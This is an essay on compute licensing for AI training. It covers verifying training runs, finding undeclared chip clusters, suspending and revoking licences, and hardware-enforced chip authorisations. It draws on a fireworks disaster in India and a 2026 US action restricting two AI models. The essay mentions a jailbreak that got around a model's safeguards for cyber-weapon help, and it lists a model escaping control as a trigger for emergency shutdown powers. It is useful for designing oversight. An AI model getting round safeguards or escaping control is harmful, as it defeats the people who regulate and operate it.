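The developer would save checkpoints throughout the run and record which data it used between them. During the run, it would send the authority a fingerprint of each checkpoint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Afterwards, the authority would choose some segments of the run at random. For each one, it would load the starting checkpoint, train on the recorded data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The match would have to be close rather than exact, because large clusters don't always round numbers the same way.

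The chance of catching a false record depends on how many segments the authority tests:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of segments that are false)^(number tested)

If 5% of the segments were false, testing 20 would give a 64% chance of catching at least one, and testing 50 would give a 92% chance. If the developer had divided a $140 million run into 1,000 segments, repeating 50 of them would cost about $7 million. With 10,000 shorter segments, repeating 50 would cost $700,000, but the developer would have to store 10,000 checkpoints. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the weights alone would take up about 8,100 terabytes.

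The test also has to run on computers that both sides trust. The developer won't want to give its weights and data to an official who could leak them, and the authority can't rely on computers that the developer controls, so the usual proposal is a neutral cluster. A mathematical proof that revealed nothing about the model would be better, but the known methods take far too much computing for a run of this size. Ansari lists rerunning among the mechanisms that still need research.

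A perfect match confirms only the run that the developer declared. To rule out a second, undeclared run, the authority would have to account for the rest of the chips' time. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 8% of them. If the records left more than 8% of the year unexplained, there would be room for another run of the same size. The authority would therefore need good records for nearly everything a large cluster does, including work that no licence covers.

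A sensible start for a national licence would be to require the raw figures, compare them with the bills and electricity meter readings, and inspect a few sites chosen at random. These checks are all possible now and would catch careless developers and many dishonest ones, though a determined developer that owned its chips might still report a false total undetected.

### Chips that nobody has declared

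All these checks start from a site the authority knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, as thresholds fall, finding the other sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail. They divide the work into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing undeclared chips.

They expect the monitored sites to stay manageable at low thresholds because every chip there is watched and inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. Tracking new chips also looks feasible because so few companies are involved. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three make the fast memory those chips need. Both tasks start from sites or companies the authority already knows, but it has to search for undeclared chips, and smaller sites leave fewer signs.

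The figures on existing chips come from Epoch AI, which had traced about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%, to particular sites. It had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners.

The 15% is a minimum, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of the remaining chips. That is still ten times as many as in the cluster in the earlier example, although they are very unlikely to all be in one place.

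Satellite images work well for finding data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. In one analysis, software found every data centre above that level in its sample and missed all four below it. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records also work less well for smaller sites, because there are more of them and they use as much power as many other buildings. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest of these.

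The effect on a licence depends on how long a site of each size would take to reach the threshold. If the chips are H100s at 40% utilisation:

| Chips | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Can outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | Usually |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | Usually |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | Often not |
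| 100 | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days | Rarely |

With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a site small enough to escape notice would need years to reach it. With a threshold of 10^24, as in the proposed ban on larger runs, a site of 1,000 chips would need a month. The figure of 10,000 chips is based on one piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a site is harder to find if its owner deliberately hides it, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

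This conflicts with the need to lower thresholds as algorithms improve. If a threshold of 10^26 FLOP fell to about 10^25 over two years, a site with 10,000 chips could reach it in one month instead of nearly ten, and the authority would have that much less time to notice.

Koopmanschap and Barten were writing about treaties, where one country may have to search another from space. A national authority has easier methods. It can require every owner of more than a certain number of chips to register, penalise those who don't, and demand sales records from chip sellers. It can then compare the register with customs declarations and large electricity accounts, as DHS did with the EPA's list. Koopmanschap and Barten left such legal and commercial questions out of their analysis, so their results may be too pessimistic for a domestic licensing regime. These domestic methods don't help with a developer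 that trains abroad.

If every new chip were registered when it left the factory, the authority would only have to search for chips sold before the registry began. This is a strong reason to start a registry early, even in a country that hasn't decided whether to require licences.

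## Suspending and revoking a licence

A licence holder that breaks a condition doesn't automatically have to stop work. Someone has to notice the breach, decide that it is serious enough to act on and issue an order, which the holder can usually appeal. This process went wrong in opposite ways in two recent cases. An Indian official suspended the licences of a fireworks business, a superior put the suspension on hold, and 13 people died in an explosion nearly 16 months later. In 2026 the US government cut off access to two AI models with a letter in which it did not explain what was wrong with them.

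### "May" or "must"

Under section 6E of India's Explosives Act, as published on India Code, the authority "may" revoke a licence or suspend it for as long as it thinks fit. It doesn't have to do either, even if the law prohibits the holder from handling explosives, although it must refuse such a person a new licence.

Canada also makes cancellation discretionary. Under the Government of Canada's *Explosives Regulations, 2013* (2013), as they stood in 2016, the Chief Inspector may cancel a licence if the holder breaks the rules more than once or endangers people by ignoring the industry's usual practices. A suspension lasts until the holder has done what is necessary to comply.

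Officials need some discretion, so that a factory doesn't have to close because a form arrived a day late. But they can also use it to avoid conflict. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), for example, penalised none of the chemical sites that had missed their security deadlines. Figures on how often authorities revoke hazardous-materials licences are hard to find, and a low rate could mean either that holders behave well or that officials ignore breaches. The share of serious breaches that led to a suspension would be a more useful figure, and a compute authority could publish it from its first year.

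If the law requires the regulator to suspend or revoke a licence after any recorded breach, an inspector has a reason not to record one that would close a factory with 200 workers.

A reasonable compromise is to make suspension mandatory for a few serious breaches that an official can establish without much judgement, and optional for the rest. For the specimen licence, the mandatory list might include refusing entry to inspectors, skipping a checkpoint test, and exceeding the compute ceiling by more than the margin of error. With a ceiling of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a 30% margin, suspension would be mandatory above about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

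### Notice, emergencies and appeals

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, an agency must tell a licence holder in writing which facts might justify suspending or revoking the licence before it starts proceedings to do so (5 U.S.C. 558(c)). It must also first give the holder a chance to show that it complies, or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Section 558(c) governs only the procedure, and other statutes determine when an agency may revoke a licence.

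Giving a licence holder the chance to start complying works for a gunpowder store, where the owner can move the excess stock to another site. It also works for some breaches of a compute licence, such as poor security. But a developer that has exceeded its ceiling can undo the extra training only by deleting the newer weights and going back to an earlier checkpoint. Lawmakers would need to specify whether that counts as complying.

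In Britain, an authority that proposes to revoke an explosives licence must first tell the holder and consider the reply, according to the Health and Safety Executive's guidance, *Refusals and revocations of authorisations*. After revocation, the holder must move the explosives to another licensed site or arrange for their disposal as soon as practicable, and must return the licence within 28 days. A law licensing AI training runs needs a similar rule for what remains, mainly the weights of the partly trained model.

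India's explosives rules entitle a licence holder to a hearing before any ordinary suspension, according to the text on Indian Kanoon, a legal database. The Government of India's *Section 118(5) in The Explosives Rules, 2008* (2008) lets the authority suspend a licence at once if it thinks a breach is likely to cause imminent danger to the public, but the authority must then hear the holder before confirming the suspension.

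In the United States, the NRC can also make an order take effect immediately. The holder can ask for a hearing, and can separately ask the presiding officer to lift the immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on mere suspicion rather than adequate evidence. The second request matters to a holder that can't wait months for the full hearing.

Under British safety law, whether work must stop during an appeal depends on the type of notice. An inspector who finds a breach can issue an improvement notice, which gives the company time to fix it, and an appeal suspends the notice. If there is a risk of serious injury, the inspector can issue a prohibition notice, which stops the activity and stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal directs otherwise. Under India's Explosives Act, all orders stay in force during an appeal by default.

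The order also has to reach the holder. In April 2026, India's explosives regulator suspended a dealer's licence and uploaded the order to its web portal. The dealer said he learned of it only after going to court to ask why he could no longer generate transport permits on the portal. In the Madras High Court's *R.Balaraman Vs The Joint Chief Controller Of Explosives* (2026), the judge found that the rules mention only delivery by post, and set the order aside 119 days after its date. The judge didn't consider whether the dealer was dangerous, and the regulator is free to start again. A compute law should explicitly make electronic delivery valid, because the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would perform another 10^25 FLOP in the three days that a letter might take to arrive.

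### Harda

The fireworks business was in Harda district, in the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, where a group of brothers ran four factories. Their licences were valid until March 2026. The Madhya Pradesh High Court's *Somesh Agrawal and Others Versus The State of Madhya Pradesh and Others* (2024), a judgment about compensation, records what officials did. In this table, "Collector" is another title for the District Magistrate, and the Commissioner is the Collector's superior.

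| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 September 2022 | The Collector suspended the licences, after notices alleging breaches of the explosives rules and licence conditions |
| 14 October 2022 | The Commissioner stayed the suspension on appeal, so the factories could operate again |
| 18 October 2022 | Two other officials reported that the owners had corrected all the defects |
| 5 September 2023 | An inspector's report led to new allegations |
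| 16 and 18 October 2023 | The Collector issued new notices asking the owners to explain themselves |
| 6 February 2024 | Explosions killed 13 people and damaged more than 60 houses |
| 15 February 2024 | The District Magistrate suspended the licences |

The first suspension lasted 18 days. The Commissioner lifted it four days before the officials reported that the defects were gone, so their report can't have been the reason. The court's summary of the facts doesn't give the reason.

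The Collector's delay is as troubling as the stay. The Collector took 41 days after the September 2023 inspection report to send the first notice. Another 111 days passed between the last notice and the explosion without any recorded decision. The emergency rule allowed a suspension without a hearing if the Collector thought the danger was imminent, but the court's summary does not show whether the Collector considered using it.

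*MP unit was making firecrackers beyond permissible limit* (Tomar and Pandey, 2024) reports, citing an unnamed official, that state investigators found the factory had been making hundreds of kilos of firecrackers under a licence for 15 kg. A District Magistrate can license no more than 15 kg, so the factory needed permission from a specialist Controller for larger amounts. If "hundreds" meant only 200 kg, the factory had more than 13 times its limit.

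NDTV's *Official Halted Work At Killer Cracker Plant, Was Overruled. Now He's Transferred* (2024) describes the findings of the 2022 inspection, which listed 11 breaches. The factory had no approved plans. It stored explosives in a two-storey building although it had permission for only one storey, and workers made fireworks in the same building. The stock was already far above the permitted amount. NDTV also reports that two earlier explosions had killed six people, and that officials had sealed the factory in 2017, but it got its licence renewed in 2018 and again in 2022. (NDTV dates the suspension to June 2022, but the court's date is more reliable.)

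The claim that the owners used political connections to get the suspension stayed is much less certain. NDTV attributed it to unnamed sources, and Deccan Herald repeated it from NDTV. The High Court's summary of the facts doesn't mention it. The Commissioner may simply have thought that the business should stay open during the appeal. That is a common reason for a stay, but it can be a bad one when the factory makes gunpowder.

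Two days after the explosion, NDTV reported that the state had transferred the Collector who had suspended the licences in 2022. The transfer is unlikely to have encouraged other officials to act. In May 2026, a blast at a fireworks factory in Dewas, in the same state, killed at least five workers. Free Press Journal's *Dewas ‘Blast’* reported that the government then suspended four officials and accused some of them of failing to inspect the factory.

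Harda also shows why compensation is a poor substitute for stopping the work. On the day of the explosion, an environmental tribunal ordered the owners to pay fixed sums for each death, injury and damaged house. The Collector calculated a total of about 182 million rupees, and officials began seizing property worth about 90 million, only half of the bill. The owners, who disputed many of the injury and housing claims, complained that the auction of this property was set to raise about 20 million.

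### How the United States withdrew two AI models

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asked officials to design a voluntary scheme for the most capable AI models. A developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The designation would depend on classified tests of the model's hacking ability, not on training compute.

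The order added that nothing in that section authorised mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits for AI models. This did not rule out licensing under other laws, because another section preserved whatever powers those laws already gave government departments.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models in any country. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that it had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

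The government's reasons became known from sources other than the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards, that could help make a cyber weapon work. According to him, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls as a last resort after the company refused. In a statement published by MLex (2026), Anthropic later said that the directive had followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

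Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a rule requiring models to be withdrawn over them would stop nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear process set out in a statute. The government had published no evidence that would let outsiders judge between the two accounts.

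#### Whether the law allowed it

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, an export-law tool for privately telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce can send one without the usual public process for making a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. This letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

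Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain". The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from everywhere. It also treated access to a model as an export. When a foreigner is inside the United States, the regulations count access as an export only if there is a "release" of the technology, and someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce itself had said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

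The government could reply that a foreign company can reproduce much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But the same regulations exclude compiled software from this kind of export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein thought the authority was plausible for the weights, and arguably for particular dangerous answers, but much less clear for all use of a model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it.

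The Administrative Procedure Act gave Anthropic little help. The company had never needed a licence for these models, so there was none to revoke. The export control statute also exempts decisions made under it from the Act's section on licences and from most ordinary court review. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later.

#### From one letter to an unpublished framework

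On 26 June, Commerce let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, the same length as the first suspension at Harda. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for releasing future models.

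OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he didn't object to extensive safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

An official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by early August, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and still secret on 6 October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the large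 companies had seen the rules, while most open-source developers had not.

In late September the heads of the leading companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing without rules. Officials decided what standard a model had to meet, who got early access and when the public could use it, with no explicit authority from Congress. They could use this power to favour friends or punish critics. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need a temporary power to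 restrict a model. It wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps to keep the right to overrule the president.

There were some grounds for suspecting favouritism. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, when it labelled the company a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Neither proves a bad motive, but written reasons would have made the suspicion easier to test.

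The June letter created a real licensing requirement by the earlier test of what happens when the authority does nothing, because foreigners couldn't use the models until Commerce acted. OpenAI's case is less clear. No order prevented it from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone, but it had just seen the government shut off a competitor's best models.

### Four powers to halt a model

Three American proposals would create a power to halt dangerous models by statute, and the European Union already has one.

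Reuters reported in October that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, says the bill would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI income exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The bill would also override some state laws.

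The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary finding. The durations in the table come from a summary by the tracking service PolicyRisk.

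The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let DHS order a developer to slow or shut down its system after certain incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its developer to fix a problem or reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

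| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Proof | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Commerce must persuade the judge that the risk is foreseeable and imminent | Presumably up to the judge |
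| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk, defined with the same casualty and damage figures | Secretary of Commerce | Written finding, or a preliminary one for a provisional order | About 45 days if provisional; up to 90 if final, and renewable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | DHS | That such an incident has happened | No fixed limit in public summaries |
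| EU AI Act | Breach of the developer's duties, or systemic risk | European Commission | Restriction must be necessary and appropriate; orders to reduce a risk need serious, substantiated concern from an evaluation | No fixed limit |

Anthropic's draft has the strongest protection against arbitrary orders, to which the company itself would be subject, but its process is slow. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk to Commerce, which would then have to prepare a case and persuade a judge. If that took another week, the 100,000-chip cluster would have performed about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP since the assessment, more than a tenth of the run in the specimen licence. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. That would prevent another department from bypassing the judge, but it could be a problem if Commerce failed to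 act.

The FRONTIER Act would allow a much faster order, but a provisional order followed by a final one could last about 135 days without renewal, longer than the whole 87-day run. Violating an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, but officials could use the emergency power only if a catastrophe was imminent.

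The AI Kill Switch Act deals better with that case, since loss of control is a trigger by itself. Its other trigger applies only once there have been ten victims, which is too late to protect them. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a useful range of responses, from throttling a model to shutting it down completely, so officials wouldn't have to choose between a full shutdown and doing nothing. A company that ignored a shutdown order could owe $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model's weights as evidence, which partly settles what happens to them afterwards.

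The Commission's powers are broader in some ways, because an ordinary breach of the AI Act can be enough to start the process. A developer that challenges a decision in the EU's courts must normally comply in the meantime, unless the court suspends the decision. But the powers apply to models on the European market, so they probably couldn't stop a training run in Texas. Even for a run in France, the Act gives the Commission no clear power to order a halt.

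The American proposals would have treated the June letter differently. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't have allowed it, since nobody claimed that Fable had caused ten deaths or escaped anyone's control. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to show a judge that the jailbreak threatened more than $1 billion in damage. It might have been able to do so on Sacks's account of the facts, but would have had no chance on Anthropic's. The FRONTIER Act would have let the Secretary act the same evening, but only with a written finding.

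None of the three looks close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still in committee, and both House bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Democrats will probably struggle to pass AI legislation even after they take control of Congress, partly because President Trump resists anything that might hold back the industry.

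### Acting in time and giving reasons

Most of these powers are for countries where anyone may train or release a model without permission, so the government has to show something close to a catastrophe before it can interfere. A licensing authority only has to show that the holder broke a condition, for example by skipping the test at 10^26 FLOP, and doesn't need to prove that the model is dangerous. For suspension, this may be the biggest practical advantage of a licence over a blocking power.

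An authority with such an easy task could also abuse it, so the proof it needs should increase with the length of the suspension. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, keeping 100,000 chips idle costs $4.8 million a day. Suppose officials fear an accident that would do $1 billion of damage, the figure in two of the bills. The suspension is worth its cost if the chance that it prevents the accident is greater than the cost divided by $1 billion:

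| Length of suspension | Cost of idle chips | Chance needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | $24 million | 2.4% |
| 45 days | $216 million | 22% |
| 135 days | $648 million | 65% |

These figures are rough. The developer could use the chips for other work, which would lower the cost of a pause, and many of the feared accidents would do far more than $1 billion of damage, which would lower the chance of an accident needed to justify one. Withdrawing a model that millions of people already use would cost much more than pausing a training run. But in each case, a credible suspicion should be enough to justify stopping for a few days, while a suspension of several months should require good evidence.

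A compute law could therefore let an official suspend a run immediately for up to five days. The order would have to state the condition the developer had broken, or the danger, and give the evidence. To keep the run suspended for longer, the authority would have to persuade an independent judge or tribunal, and renewals would require new evidence. The order would lapse if nobody defended it in time.

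Secret evidence complicates cases about hacking or weapons. India's Explosives Act partly solves this by requiring the authority to record its reasons in writing, even when it withholds them from the licence holder in the public interest. In a compute case, a judge with security clearance could read the full reasons, while the developer received a summary detailed enough to fix the problem. A few sentences about the jailbreak would probably have been enough for Anthropic to start a repair or prepare a reply.

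These rules guard against hasty decisions but not delay, so the law also needs to set a deadline for officials. Once the authority has sent a notice alleging a serious breach, it might have 30 days to suspend the licence, close the case or explain in writing why it needs longer. At Harda, such a rule would have forced the Collector to decide by 17 November 2023, 81 days before the explosion, though the decision might still have been wrong. A cluster could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, so a deadline of two or three days would make more sense for AI while training continues.

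Similarly, the order should stay in force during an appeal unless the appeal body gives written reasons for lifting it, and where safety is at issue, someone independent should inspect the site first. At Harda a single inspection might not have been enough, because officials reported within days that the owners had corrected everything. An unannounced second visit a month later would have been a better check. Likewise, the authority would repeat a failed test itself before a training run resumed, and again at the next checkpoint.

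The authority should also publish its decisions, including those not to suspend a licence after a serious breach. A developer could then see whether officials had treated a competitor with the same flaw differently, and people living near a factory like the one at Harda could ask why it was still open.

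## Making a revocation take effect

After a gunpowder licence is revoked, someone still has to lock the shed, move the stock elsewhere and tell suppliers to stop delivering. If the licence was for training an AI model, someone has to stop the chips and then decide what happens to the partly trained model.

### Emptying the site, and who pays

Officials can seal a fireworks factory on the day of the order, as they did at Harda in 2017. A seal stops the work but leaves the explosives where they are, near houses. In Britain, the former licence holder has to move or dispose of them, normally at their own expense. Another licensed site can take them only within the limit of its own licence, so a store licensed for 3,000 kg that already holds 2,500 kg can take only 500 kg more.

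Burning or dissolving a radioactive source doesn't remove its radioactivity, so the source has to go somewhere too. It usually goes back to the supplier, to another licensed user or to a national store. Under the Euratom directive, anyone who wants a high-activity source must first arrange for its eventual removal and provide financial security, or something equivalent, that would cover the cost even if the holder went bankrupt. It is better to require this at the start, because a company that has just lost its licence may have little money and no reason to cooperate. In Goiânia, a clinic moved out and left its source behind. Even a planned removal can go wrong. The $156 million accident at the University of Washington happened while contractors were removing an unwanted source for a government programme.

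If nobody pays, the state may end up with the material. The ammonium nitrate in Beirut came from a ship that officials had detained, and it stayed in the port's warehouse because nobody took responsibility for selling or removing it.

Revoking a compute licence leaves no hazardous material to remove. The chips are harmless by themselves, and their owner can use them for other work. But dealing with the model is difficult, and it gets harder with time.

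### Before a run: refusing the chips

A training run is easiest to stop before it starts. Cloud companies already suspend the accounts of customers who break their terms, and Ansari rates this as one of the few enforcement methods a regulator could use today. If providers had to check a developer's licence before each large order, as suggested earlier, a revoked licence would fail the check.

For contracts already signed, the law would need to require the provider to stop supplying the developer, and protect the provider from being sued for doing so. It should also settle who pays for the idle machines. If a provider took two weeks to find a new customer for 100,000 chips, it would lose about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour. The developer lost the licence, so it should probably pay, and the provider could ask for a deposit in advance.

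A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a precedent for controlling the supply of computing power. Under the rule, the operator of an overseas data centre may need a licence to start supplying significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, even from chips it already has. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes the rule and a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the department license remote access to chips. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, said in November that it wanted Congress to put the new rules into statute, which suggests that their present legal basis may not be very secure. A training licence would differ from the rule by depending on what the customer planned to do rather than on who the customer was.

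If a developer owns its chips, a regulator can't enforce a revocation by having a cloud contract cancelled. Belfield suggests that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. A company that plans to expand would then have a strong reason to keep its licence. But the rule would affect only future purchases, and a company that already has 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP every month without buying more.

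### During a run: stopping it and keeping the checkpoint

If the developer rents its chips, the authority can order the cloud provider to stop the training run. If the developer owns them, its own staff have to stop the run, perhaps with an inspector watching. The last resort is to cut the power, which would also switch off everything else at the site, including any services for the public.

If there is time, it is better for the developer to save a checkpoint before ending the job. If it normally saves one every hour and the power fails just before the next, the 100,000-chip cluster loses up to $200,000 of work. That is small next to the cost of the run, so an authority shouldn't hesitate over it in a real emergency.

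The order must specify what the developer has to save. To resume training exactly where it stopped, the developer needs the weights, more precise copies of them, and running averages that guide the next adjustments to the weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, trained with a common method, these files take up about 5.7 terabytes, seven times the size of the weights alone.

Deleting the checkpoint at once would make an appeal nearly worthless, since a developer that won would have to start training again. It would also destroy evidence, which the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve. But if the developer keeps the checkpoint as before, it still has a working model of uncertain danger. A compromise is to encrypt the file and split the key between the developer and a court, so that neither can open it alone. This is roughly the closest equivalent to a padlock on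 a gunpowder store, and it uses ordinary technology. It covers only the copies the authority knows about, so the licence should require the developer to keep a list of every copy from the first day.

The British rule on explosives suggests that, once the appeals are over, the developer could sell the checkpoint to another developer with a suitable licence instead of deleting it. A sale would recover some of the money, and it makes sense if the authority revoked the licence for poor security or false reports. If the model itself was the problem, the authority should order its deletion.

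### After a run: restricting or deleting the model

When users reach a model only through its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. But the company still had the weights, so it could restore both models when the controls ended.

To go further, an authority has to secure the weights or have the developer delete them. Ordering deletion has some precedent. A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the models it had developed with its users' photos and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

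A developer's sworn statement that it has deleted a model is much weaker evidence than an empty storage shed, because an inspector can watch the developer delete a file but can't see whether other copies exist. A company that runs its model in several countries will have copies in each of them, and its cloud partners may have more. Ansari contrasts this with nuclear material, which nobody can duplicate. The files for frontier models are very large, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to notice, but that helps only a little once a model is in wide use.

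If the developer has published the weights, a revocation can't bring them back. The authority can order the developer to take down its own copy and can forbid companies in its territory to offer the model as a service. Most large companies would obey, but the order would do nothing about copies on private computers or in other countries.

Before a training run there is no model to secure, and during the run there are usually a few files in places the licence has already named. After publication there may be thousands of copies whose owners nobody has listed. This is the strongest practical reason to require a licence before training. A separate licence for release is still worth having, because the authority loses most of its power over the model once it is published.

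### Permission that runs out

A revocation takes effect only if officials act, whereas a short-term permission expires unless they renew it. Short terms therefore protect the public against slow officials as well as dishonest developers. If the factory at Harda had been given permission for only 30 days at a time, officials would have had to decide three times between the last notice and the explosion whether to renew it.

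Short terms work only if applying for renewal doesn't automatically extend them. India extends explosives licences this way, and under the US Administrative Procedure Act a licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire while a timely renewal application is pending. A compute law could keep that rule for the 12-month licence in the earlier specimen and add a shorter authorisation to operate that always lapsed on its expiry date.

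With authorisations of 14 days, an 87-day run would need six renewals. If the authority was a day late with one renewal in a hundred, the expected cost of idle chips would be about $290,000 per run, which the developer could absorb. But if the authority was a week late with every renewal, it would add six weeks and about $200 million to the run, so the law should give the developer a quick way to get a court decision.

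### A licence that the chip checks

A chip-level licence would build this expiry into the hardware. The chip would work fully only while it had a valid digital authorisation. The designs differ, but Ansari describes their main parts, which would work roughly like this:

1. The factory gives each chip an identity and permanently stores the authority's public key in it. The public key is a number that lets the chip check the authority's digital signature but not produce one.
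2. The chip generates a random number, and the owner sends this to the authority with a request for permission.
3. If the developer's licence is in order, the authority signs a short message containing the random number and an allowance. For two weeks' work by one chip in the 100,000-chip cluster, the allowance would be about 4.8 × 10^20 operations.
4. The chip checks the signature and the random number, accepts the allowance and counts it down as it works.
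5. Before the allowance runs out, the owner asks for another. The reply can arrive as an ordinary file, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. For this reason, people call the scheme "offline licensing".
6. If no new authorisation arrives, the allowance reaches zero. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, the chip then stops working. In a scheme from RAND, a research organisation, it falls to 1% of its normal performance.

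At 1% of its normal performance, the 100,000-chip cluster would take about eight years instead of 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The authority would only have to withhold the next message to enforce a revocation.

The simplest versions count all operations, whatever their purpose. If the authority let the allowance lapse, the owner would also be unable to use those chips for weather forecasts or customer service. That is acceptable for a cluster used only for training, but harsh on a data centre with many kinds of customer. But this is the only tool discussed here that could also restrict the use of published weights, because a model needs chips to run. It would work only on chips with the mechanism, and the millions sold so far don't have it.

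Some of the parts already exist:

| Part | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A chip that can prove its identity and check its own basic software | In products, including NVIDIA's H100 |
| Processor features that a customer pays to unlock | Intel has sold server processors with these |
| Software that reports where chips are and how they are working | In products, but can't switch chips off |
| Checking a chip's location by timing its replies | Demonstrated on H100s |
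| A secure counter of operations | Designs only |
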